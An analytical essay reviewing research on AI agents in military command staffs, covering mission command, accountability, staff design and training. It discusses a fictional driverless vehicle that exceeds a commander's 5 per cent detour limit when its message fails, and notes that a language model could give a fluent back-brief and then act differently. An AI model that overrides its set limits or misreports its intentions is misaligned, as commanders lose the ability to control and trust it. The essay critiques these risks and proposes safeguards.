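The more favourable ratings rest largely on a fictional story. A soldier needs surgery, aircraft cannot reach the unit, and the commander sends the casualty to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to send a notification and a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves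 the change only after it has set off. The researchers invented the vehicle's behaviour, so the story illustrates mission command with a machine but cannot show that a real machine is capable of it.

Both assessments find that machines are incapable of mutual trust. A commander can gain confidence in a vehicle from its record, but the vehicle cannot trust the commander in return because it risks nothing by relying on him or her. Designers still have to make up for some of what a subordinate's trust, and occasional distrust, contributes. For example, a lieutenant will query a senseless order, and a planning agent should likewise query an entry of 150,000 litres from a planner who probably meant 15,000.

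Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes" on shared understanding, meaning that a machine can have a working model of the mission, its purpose and its limits. That answer is generous, because they also write that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that nobody has measured or even defined the machine's. In their story, the vehicle confirms its orders in a back-brief, a summary that a subordinate gives the commander before setting out. But a language model could write a fluent back-brief and then act differently. It would be safer to test the agent in a dozen awkward situations beforehand and compare its choices with the ones the commander wanted.

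*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that machines cannot supply a commander's intentions or ethical leadership, so people will matter more as AI spreads. This argument is stronger against using machines as commanders, who must form an intent, than against using them as subordinates, who must follow one. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* argues that machines also cannot grasp the premises of manoeuvre warfare, which targets the enemy's will, so human-machine teams will tend towards positional warfare, which wears the enemy down.

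Current language models can discuss an enemy's morale at length, so the claim that they cannot grasp the idea is now too strong, though they may or may not judge morale well. An agent is probably most likely to fail on the parts of the intent that the commander never stated. Mission orders present the same difficulty, because someone has to turn a broad purpose into goals and limits that software can apply.

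The detour in the story is the hardest case. A human driver who made the same choice would probably earn praise, and Hepworth and colleagues count it as disciplined initiative. On an hour's journey, the vehicle exceeded the 5 per cent limit by little more than a minute. But it put the mission's purpose ahead of a limit when nobody answered, which would be dangerous if the limit existed to keep it away from a village. The commander's order also does not make clear whether the vehicle had to wait for an answer or only to send a message. Orders to a machine therefore have to state which limits may be exceeded, which never may, and what to do when communications fail, although a trained soldier can often work this out unaided.

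Risk acceptance is the least convincing "yes" in the table. The argument for it is that machines are good at calculating and comparing risks. In the story, the vehicle offers three routes, from fast and exposed to slow and hidden, and the commander chooses the middle one. The vehicle's calculation is useful, but an army would not call it accepting a risk, because the casualty bears the danger and the commander answers for the choice.

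### Meaningful human command or control

Hepworth and colleagues conclude that armed forces should replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They define meaningful human control as an operator directly supervising a system and being able to intervene. Under meaningful human command, a commander sets the purpose and the limits, and the machine chooses how to act within them. Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, used advance care directives as a model, in which patients state beforehand what treatment they would accept.

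They argue partly from the familiar worry that links can be jammed and humans can be slow to answer. They also argue that armies already assign responsibility through command. A colonel answers for the regiment without being expected to oversee every action of every soldier.

Much of the contrast depends on a narrow definition of control. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes "life-cycle" approaches, in which people exercise control through research, design and testing as well as at the moment of attack. By that definition, the 5 per cent rule in the story and the months of testing before the mission are both forms of control. Meaningful human command then moves control earlier without replacing it. This is a sensible response to jamming, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever writes the limits to foresee the situations that matter.

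According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase lets the human role vary with the situation, so a supply vehicle might need less supervision than a weapon. But it still includes "control", so it is weak support for dropping the idea of control, and somebody has to decide what each context requires. Lushenko notes that writers often use "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" interchangeably, and that it is unclear how to measure either.

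### Who answers for the result

Command at a distance could leave people answerable for results they could not influence. Suppose the vehicle in the story had taken its detour through a minefield while out of contact. The commander had given a sensible order, the testers had certified the vehicle, and nobody could have stopped it in time.

Putting a person closer to the decision does not necessarily help. Bode warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful", appearing to have control without affecting the decision. That person may be worse off than the distant commander, because their signed approval makes them the obvious person to blame.

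Bode describes the underlying problem as distributed agency, meaning that the capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction of people and machines, not from either alone. Before the commander in a headquarters picks a plan, engineers have chosen what the planning software learns from, staff officers have chosen which reports to enter, and the software has ranked the plans. The division of agency between people and machines varies from one arrangement to another.

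This describes well how such decisions come about, but it does not settle who should answer for them. If everyone played a small part, each person can blame the others. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a machine, so there is no gap in accountability. The chain proves that people were involved, but not which of them was at fault. They also want to ensure accountability at "the gestalt level of a military unit", which makes the problem worse because an army can court-martial an officer but not a battalion.

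A fairer rule would hold people responsible for what they could see, predict and direct. The commander would answer for using the vehicle, for the limits set in the order and for ignoring any warnings. The testers would answer for faults that proper tests would have found. Kahn and colleagues reason similarly that if standing instructions require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the cause of a bad result is a decision high in the organisation, not an operator's bias.

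Armies traditionally go further and hold commanders responsible even for subordinates' failures that they did not cause. This is reasonable partly because commanders can train, question and remove their subordinates. A commander who receives a commercial AI model bought by a ministry has much less power to do any of this. For the same responsibility to be fair, the army would have to share the test results with the commander and let them restrict the agent or refuse to use it, much as Wood's handlers could stop an unlawful task.

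### Mutual work and unequal authority

A planner and an AI agent can depend equally on each other's work without having the same authority or responsibility. The planner depends on the agent's fuel calculation, and the agent depends on the planner's report of a weak bridge. The agent may also direct the planner through warnings and questions. But only an authorized officer may release the order, and only a person can answer for it at an inquiry. A study by Lushenko and Sparrow, cited by Hepworth and colleagues, found American cadets more willing to deploy in teams where people direct machines than in teams where machines direct people.

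This asymmetry is compatible with Johnson and Bradshaw's account of joint work, which does not require equal authority and treats the chain of command as one source of interdependence. Unequal responsibility adds to what the parties need from each other. A driver waiting for a convoy needs to know when it will arrive, while the officer responsible for the convoy also needs to know what the agent assumed, which routes it rejected and who changed the figures. The officer also needs a record of this that will still be available at an inquiry.

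The asymmetry limits what the account can explain, because its model of trust applies fully only when a person trusts an agent. Only the person has something to lose. Interdependence analysis also rates what each party can do, not what it is allowed to do. An agent and an officer might both be rated green for choosing a target, and the colours would not show that the choice is reserved for the officer. Designers have to take that rule from the law and the army's own orders, then mark in the table the decisions an agent may not make, however capable it is.

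## How command teams could be organised

A designer who knows which decisions an agent may not make must still work out which people should work side by side and how often two cells need to talk. One way to do this comes from the sociologist James Thompson, who argued in *Organizations in Action* (1967) that the coordination two units need depends on how work passes between them.

### Three patterns of interdependence

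*The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) reviews Thompson's account of interdependence and the research that followed it. In pooled interdependence, units work separately and somebody combines their results at the end. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input. In reciprocal interdependence, each unit's output is an input for the other, so both have to keep adjusting.

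| Pattern | Coordination it needs | Example from a brigade staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Rules | Every battalion reports its casualties at six o'clock in the same format |
| Sequential | A schedule | The intelligence cell finishes its estimate of the enemy before the plans cell drafts courses of action |
| Reciprocal | Mutual adjustment, in which units exchange information and change their work as they go | The planners pick a route, the supply cell finds too little fuel for it, and the planners change the timing, which changes the fuel needed |

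Rules take little effort once someone has written them, whereas mutual adjustment takes up people's time on both sides. According to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, Nickols's (2019) list of Thompson's claims, organisations therefore try to put people who must constantly adjust to each other in one small group with some freedom to act. When work crosses group boundaries, they use committees if it is sequential and task forces if it is reciprocal.

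Dividing a staff into cells by subject suits pooled work, but planning an attack is mostly reciprocal work. Staffs compensate for this mismatch by drawing people from several cells into planning teams, which are task forces in Thompson's sense.

Raveendran and colleagues criticise the older research for treating the pattern of interdependence as fixed by the technology, when designers can change it. An AI agent can change it too. If a planning agent can read the current fuel stocks, it can adjust the route and fuel plans to each other by itself, and the supply cell only has to check the result. The two cells then work in sequence, which saves time, but the planners and supply officers no longer have the conversations in which they learned about each other's problems.

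### When one cell gets faster

If a plans cell's agent drafts four courses of action an hour and the supply cell can check only two, twelve will be waiting after six hours. A new one will then wait six hours to be checked.

The queue grows faster if the work is reciprocal. If half of all checks, including repeat checks, lead to a correction and another check, a plan takes two checks on average (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). The supply cell then clears only one plan an hour. Its corrections also arrive late, perhaps after the planners have moved on to a different version.

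Some parts of a headquarters already work faster than others can keep up with. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) quotes an account of a US Army division in which the main command post often outpaced the supply and protection staff, who worked at separate sites. An AI agent in the main post would widen the gap, especially if it produced as much as the tools in the Air Force's DASH trials.

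Giving the supply cell its own agent moves the queue to whoever approves the result, usually the commander. Building the supply cell's limits into the planning agent would be better, because fewer drafts would fail. If only one check in ten led to a correction, the same supply cell would clear 1.8 plans an hour. The plans cell should also send out no more drafts than the next cell can check.

How an army judges its cells also matters. In Thompson's account, organisations judge units that work to a schedule by whether they fill their quotas, and units that adjust to each other by how much confidence their neighbours have in them. A plans cell judged by its number of courses of action would have a strong incentive to send the supply cell more than it could handle. An army that adds agents should therefore ask the supply officers whether the plans have become easier to support.

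### Agents inside existing cells

The most cautious proposal keeps a headquarters' existing cells, such as intelligence and supply, and gives each one AI tools that its officers would direct for their own work. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, expect change to begin this way. Over time, perhaps decades, the tools would spread through the whole headquarters, which would then need fewer people.

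*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that would let a staff develop and analyse its courses of action at the same time. An officer comparing a frontal attack with an encirclement would immediately see the likely results of each. Officers could correct a plan by speaking, sketching on a board or marking part of it "bad", and the commander would decide when it was good enough. The proposal combines steps of the planning process, but neither paper calls for merging the cells themselves. A tool that every cell shared would make such a merger easier.

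The evidence for these proposals is thin. McDowell and colleagues illustrate theirs with fictional soldiers, and Madison and colleagues describe an interface they have not tested with a working staff. Their historical cases are more useful. By their account, American units in the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah relied on radio without briefing each other face to face, and the resulting confusion contributed to an A-10 aircraft attacking US Marines.

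McDowell and colleagues also argue that officers build enough common understanding to act together under stress by repeating orders, restating them in their own words and discussing them in groups. These habits look inefficient, and engineers often try to automate them. An agent could send a new plan to every battalion in seconds, but the battalion commanders would not understand it as well as if they had spent an hour explaining it back to the brigade commander.

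### Smaller staffs that direct many agents

Benjamin Jensen, who directs a research group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), wants a bigger change. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven't changed much*, he argues that staffs have grown too large to coordinate well, and that an enemy can easily find and hit their command posts. His 2025 study with Matthew Strohmeyer of the company Scale AI compares three replacements for what they call the Napoleonic staff.

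In the Networked Staff design, each section keeps a few people, who direct an agent that helps with the section's work. The agents exchange data directly. For example, the intelligence agent sends likely enemy moves to the artillery agent, which checks possible targets against the available ammunition. People review the results before the commander receives them. The design depends heavily on the links between agents.

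The Relational Staff has the fewest people. Agents form clusters that each produce a complete plan, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, gives the clusters their tasks and chooses between their plans. One cluster might plan a defence while another plans an early attack. This structure relies heavily on the switcher asking good questions. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that an enemy could try to kill or blackmail the few people qualified for the job.

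In the Adaptive Staff, a small group works with a planning agent. Operations agents adjust its plans for factors such as supplies and enemy movements, then send the changes back. The commander directs the staff, but the agents also influence each other through this loop. Planning is continuous, which keeps plans current but could leave other cells working from outdated versions.

Jensen and Strohmeyer gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a library of more than 200 texts, including works on sociology and on American and Chinese doctrine. The models helped develop the three designs and then scored them against three Chinese campaigns, producing 90 scores for each design. Groups of about ten experienced officers discussed the output in three workshops.

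| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff scored highest overall, but the Relational Staff did better against a landing. Jensen's claim in Defense One that the Adaptive Staff beat the alternatives "in each case" is wrong if it refers to the campaigns. The Adaptive Staff's published overall average also doesn't quite match its campaign averages. If each campaign supplied a third of the scores, the overall average should be 4.23, which would still put it first.

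A larger problem is that the scores are language models' ratings of designs that the same models had helped to write. The statistically significant differences show only that these ratings were fairly consistent. No staff planned anything under any of the designs, and the models did not rate a conventional staff for comparison. The study therefore provides no evidence for its finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than larger ones.

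Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and recommend several years of wargames to test competing designs. That is the right next step, but somebody without a stake in the outcome should run the wargames. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, according to the CSIS summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. Strohmeyer's employer makes Donovan, the AI platform the researchers used.

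According to the summary, people would also take control if the networks fail. That is easier in the Networked Staff, where each section still has specialists, than in the Relational Staff, where a commander and a few switchers would have to replace several teams of agents.

### What officers will accept

Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, examined how Australian Army officers viewed automation and what their views could mean for command and control. They interviewed 17 serving officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell expect machines that can work without human direction to become team members in practice, but argue that this depends on how soldiers choose to use them. Several interviewees worried about the growing range, precision and speed of modern weapons, which helps explain the interest in automation.

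The study's main contribution to staff design is its emphasis on military culture. Neads and colleagues point out that French tanks in 1940 were in many respects better than German ones, but French officers dismissed fast armoured attacks because they doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out an offensive. A new staff design could fail in the same way if officers think it doesn't suit their soldiers, or if it abolishes the section where they made their careers. Eighteen interviews can identify such attitudes but can't show how common they are, and the officers were discussing systems that most armies did not yet have.

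### Two exercises with an AI planner

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens when officers plan with AI, drawn from two American military exercises in July 2025 that used Donovan.

On 18 July, students on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame about the Pacific at the US Army War College. Because of earlier experience, the organisers had discouraged one team from using AI at the start. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked the software for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe that the first answer anchored the team's thinking, keeping later ideas too close to it, and that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

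In the exercise on 1 July, Army strategists in training wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so the recommendation did not anchor them in that respect. But neither the students nor the software mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent.

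That conclusion is too strong, because Taiwan is among the most discussed subjects in Chinese-American relations and the students overlooked it too. The exercise shows that an AI tool may not mention something important if nobody asks about it. A staff could reduce this risk by asking an agent what the plan leaves out, or by having an experienced outsider read it.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They don't report how many people took part or how a comparable team performed without AI. They also didn't measure shared understanding, although the remark about the machine suggests that the team disagreed about whether its own plan worked. The software ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer model might well have taken the resource limits into account, but plans that are usually right could anchor people even more.

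The most useful advice is that people should think about a problem before they ask the AI. A team that has listed its own resources is more likely to notice when the AI's plan exceeds them.

### A planning cell of six people and three agents

A hypothetical cell belongs to a brigade that has to cross a river before dawn without the enemy noticing and without sending tanks through a nearby village. The drafting agent writes courses of action, the enemy agent looks for ways the enemy could defeat them, and the supply agent calculates fuel and ammunition. None of the agents can send an order.

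| Person | Main job | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead planner | Turns the commander's goals into written limits | Whether each plan serves the goals |
| Intelligence officer | Directs the enemy agent | What each plan assumes about the enemy |
| Operations planner | Directs the drafting agent | Movements and timing |
| Supply planner | Directs the supply agent | Fuel, ammunition and roads |
| Agent coordinator | Manages the agents' permissions and workload | Which data the agents used and which they could not open |
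| Junior planner | Plans the crossing by hand | Where the agents' plans differ from the handmade one |

The commander sets the goals, and only the commander can change them. The lead planner can change the written limits, for instance by widening the area around a village that tanks must avoid. An AI agent that finds two limits incompatible has to report this and wait.

Suppose a commander asks at 8 p.m. for three courses of action by midnight, and the drafting agent produces twenty within minutes. The intelligence officer, the operations planner and the supply planner each need 15 minutes to check a plan, so checking all twenty would take each of them five hours, compared with 45 minutes for three. The lead planner therefore asks the agent for the best plan at each of three crossing sites, so that it doesn't produce three versions of the same idea.

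Any of the six team members can stop any agent immediately, without giving a reason first. Only the lead planner can restart it, after the coordinator has reported what went wrong. Stopping a drafting agent needlessly delays the work by a few minutes, and junior members might hesitate if they had to justify stopping an agent beforehand.

By 10.30 p.m. the commander has chosen a plan, and the engineers report that the bridge will open at 3 a.m. instead of 2 a.m. The drafting agent revises the timetable, and the change reaches other cells in different ways. The smoke that hides the crossing has to fit both the bridge's new opening time and the guns' other tasks, so the operations planner calls the artillery cell and they agree on a new time. The fuel trucks follow the tanks, so their new departure time goes out with the regular half-hourly update. The battalions keep sending their usual reports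 in the usual format. Ordinary software numbers each version of the plan and records which cells have accepted it.

At 10.50 p.m. the network fails. The supply cell has accepted the new version, but the artillery cell has not confirmed it. A simple rule that returned every cell to the last version they had all accepted would be dangerous here, because that version starts the smoke more than an hour before the bridge is ready, which would show the enemy where to look.

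The plan therefore needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the network. The artillery fires smoke only when an observer at the bridge calls for it by field telephone, regardless of the time in the plan. The lead planner also sends an officer by road with the new version. The supply agent runs on a local computer and can keep calculating, but it must label its stock figures as dating from 10.50 p.m. The cell can't reach the other two agents, which run on distant servers, so it continues from the junior planner's paper copy. When the network returns, the planners compare versions with the other cells before they restart any agent.

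This cell resembles the Networked Staff because specialists direct the agents in their own fields. It may be too small for a brigade that has to plan a second operation while fighting the first. An army could test this by running the same exercise with cells of four, six and ten people and cutting the network at an unexpected moment in each.

### Roles based on joint requirements

In the example, the supply planner sits with the operations planner because routes and fuel affect each other. A designer could use interdependence analysis to find such pairs and assign people based on them, instead of starting from the traditional sections.

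One objection is that joint requirements change with every operation, while people need stable jobs, superiors and careers. For organisations with unusual tasks, Thompson suggested keeping specialists in permanent groups for administration and sending them to task forces for operations. Supply officers could then belong to a supply section that trains and promotes them, but work beside the planners during a battle.

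The agent coordinator is a newer role. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect the officers in smaller staffs to combine several agents into one workflow and to question the agents' recommendations. But a coordinator who had to judge every output would become a bottleneck, like the switcher in the Relational Staff. In the example, the coordinator manages the agents and their data, while the specialists judge the content.

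A few people may have to check more plans than they can read. Limiting the number of plans helps only if the commander accepts fewer options. If the checks still take too long, the cell should concentrate on mistakes that would be hard to reverse and leave smaller errors for the units to correct.

### Training people and agents together

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested ways of preparing people to work with an agent. Sixty university participants, most of whom regularly played video games, each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one flown by an agent. The task was to identify targets and then the weapons of the hostile ones, which meant flying within range of those weapons. The agent's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to have the agent identify the weapons.

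Twenty people read a six-page description of the agent, twenty flew a practice round with it, and twenty received only basic instructions. The two prepared groups were quicker to give the agent the dangerous work. Those who practised with it were more willing to let it choose its own targets, while those who read about it played more cautiously. Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the rest.

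Preparation therefore changed how people used the agent without clearly improving the result. The game lasted only four rounds of four minutes, and the unprepared group began to discover the same strategy on its own. In a war, learning by trial and error would get people killed, so faster learning could matter more than it did in the game. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining written information, structured training and free experimentation. A headquarters should add faults to that training, such as missing data or an agent that exceeds a limit, because participants also need to learn when to stop the agent.

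Co-learning goes further, because the people and the agent keep adapting to each other during the work. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of this process. One of its equations describes how quickly an agent's authority *U* changes:

d*U*/d*t* = *k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃*σ*

Here *T* is the person's trust in the agent, *S* is how far the two share an understanding of the situation, and *σ* is uncertainty in the surroundings. In their example, an officer and an agent assess whether a cyber-attack on an air-defence network would cause too much harm to civilians. With the values they chose, the initial rate is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18, so the agent gains authority.

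For about half an hour of simulated time, both parties learn and the assessment stays barely favourable. Trust then collapses faster than the controls can reduce the agent's authority, and the expected military advantage disappears. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the balance is fragile when uncertainty is high.

The simulation had no human participants, so it shows only what follows from its assumptions. One troubling assumption is that trust affects the rate at which the agent gains authority more than uncertainty does. If all the quantities run from 0 to 1, complete trust adds 0.45 to that rate, while complete uncertainty subtracts only 0.25. An officer who fully trusted the agent would therefore keep giving it more authority even if nobody knew what was happening. A real headquarters should set an upper limit on the agent's authority that does not rise with trust.

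Evidence from studies with people is limited. Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment with a simulated search-and-rescue robot in which structured co-learning improved people's understanding of their partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Bowers and colleagues found something similar.

Co-learning can also make a staff less flexible. McDowell and colleagues describe how the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke trained officers to be interchangeable, so that they could predict each other's actions without communicating. An agent that has adapted to one planner's habits may confuse that planner's replacement. McDowell and colleagues want trained leaders to control when the software learns and from what, and they point out that it could preserve experience that units now lose when people change posts. The staff should also write down what it learns about the agent,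 so that newcomers can benefit from that experience.

### Keeping the skills that planning teaches

Junior officers learn to plan by doing calculations, drawing routes and having their mistakes corrected. Agents can do most of this work, but relying on them would leave the army with fewer people able to check the agents in ten years. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that routinely leaving the thinking to machines will weaken officers' judgement, and a commentator in The Cipher Brief warns that push-button planning could harm future leaders' critical analysis. Jensen and Strohmeyer, who favour smaller staffs, concede that using agents puts at risk what officers learn from the "painful planning process".

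McDowell and colleagues imagine a different apprenticeship for a fictional Staff Sergeant Hill. Hill first compares the machine's interpretations of images and sound with the originals, then analyses plans in the intelligence, artillery and supply cells, and later joins a team that develops plans. This career would give Hill a broad view of the staff's work. But it consists mostly of judging a machine's output, and nobody has shown that people can learn to judge plans well without having made many themselves.

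The junior planner in the six-person cell makes a plan by hand so that somebody stays in practice in case the network fails. If the junior planner finishes it before seeing the agents' drafts, the cell also has a plan that those drafts have not influenced. This takes up one of the six people, whom a commander under pressure will be tempted to use for something else. Planning by hand only in training would free that person during operations, but the officers might then be out of practice after several months of war.

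None of these studies followed officers long enough to measure a loss of skill. An army could measure this by having staffs plan one operation without AI every six months and comparing the results over several years.

### When everyone agrees on a plan nobody understands

An agent can give every cell the same clear summary of a plan. The officers may then all agree with the plan even though none of them could explain the reasons behind it, such as why it uses a northern crossing. They would discover this only when something went wrong and each cell improvised differently.

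The back-brief is a partial remedy, because it requires subordinates to explain their part of the plan to the commander. It works less well if an agent writes the explanation, because the subordinate may only be reading it aloud. Commanders should ask for back-briefs without agent-written notes, at least for the parts of a plan on which other units depend.

A researcher could measure understanding by asking the six planners separately why the plan uses one crossing, what would make them abandon it and which cell they would have to tell. Some questions should concern events that the agent's summary doesn't mention, such as the bridge opening an hour late, because matching answers might only mean that all six planners are repeating the summary.
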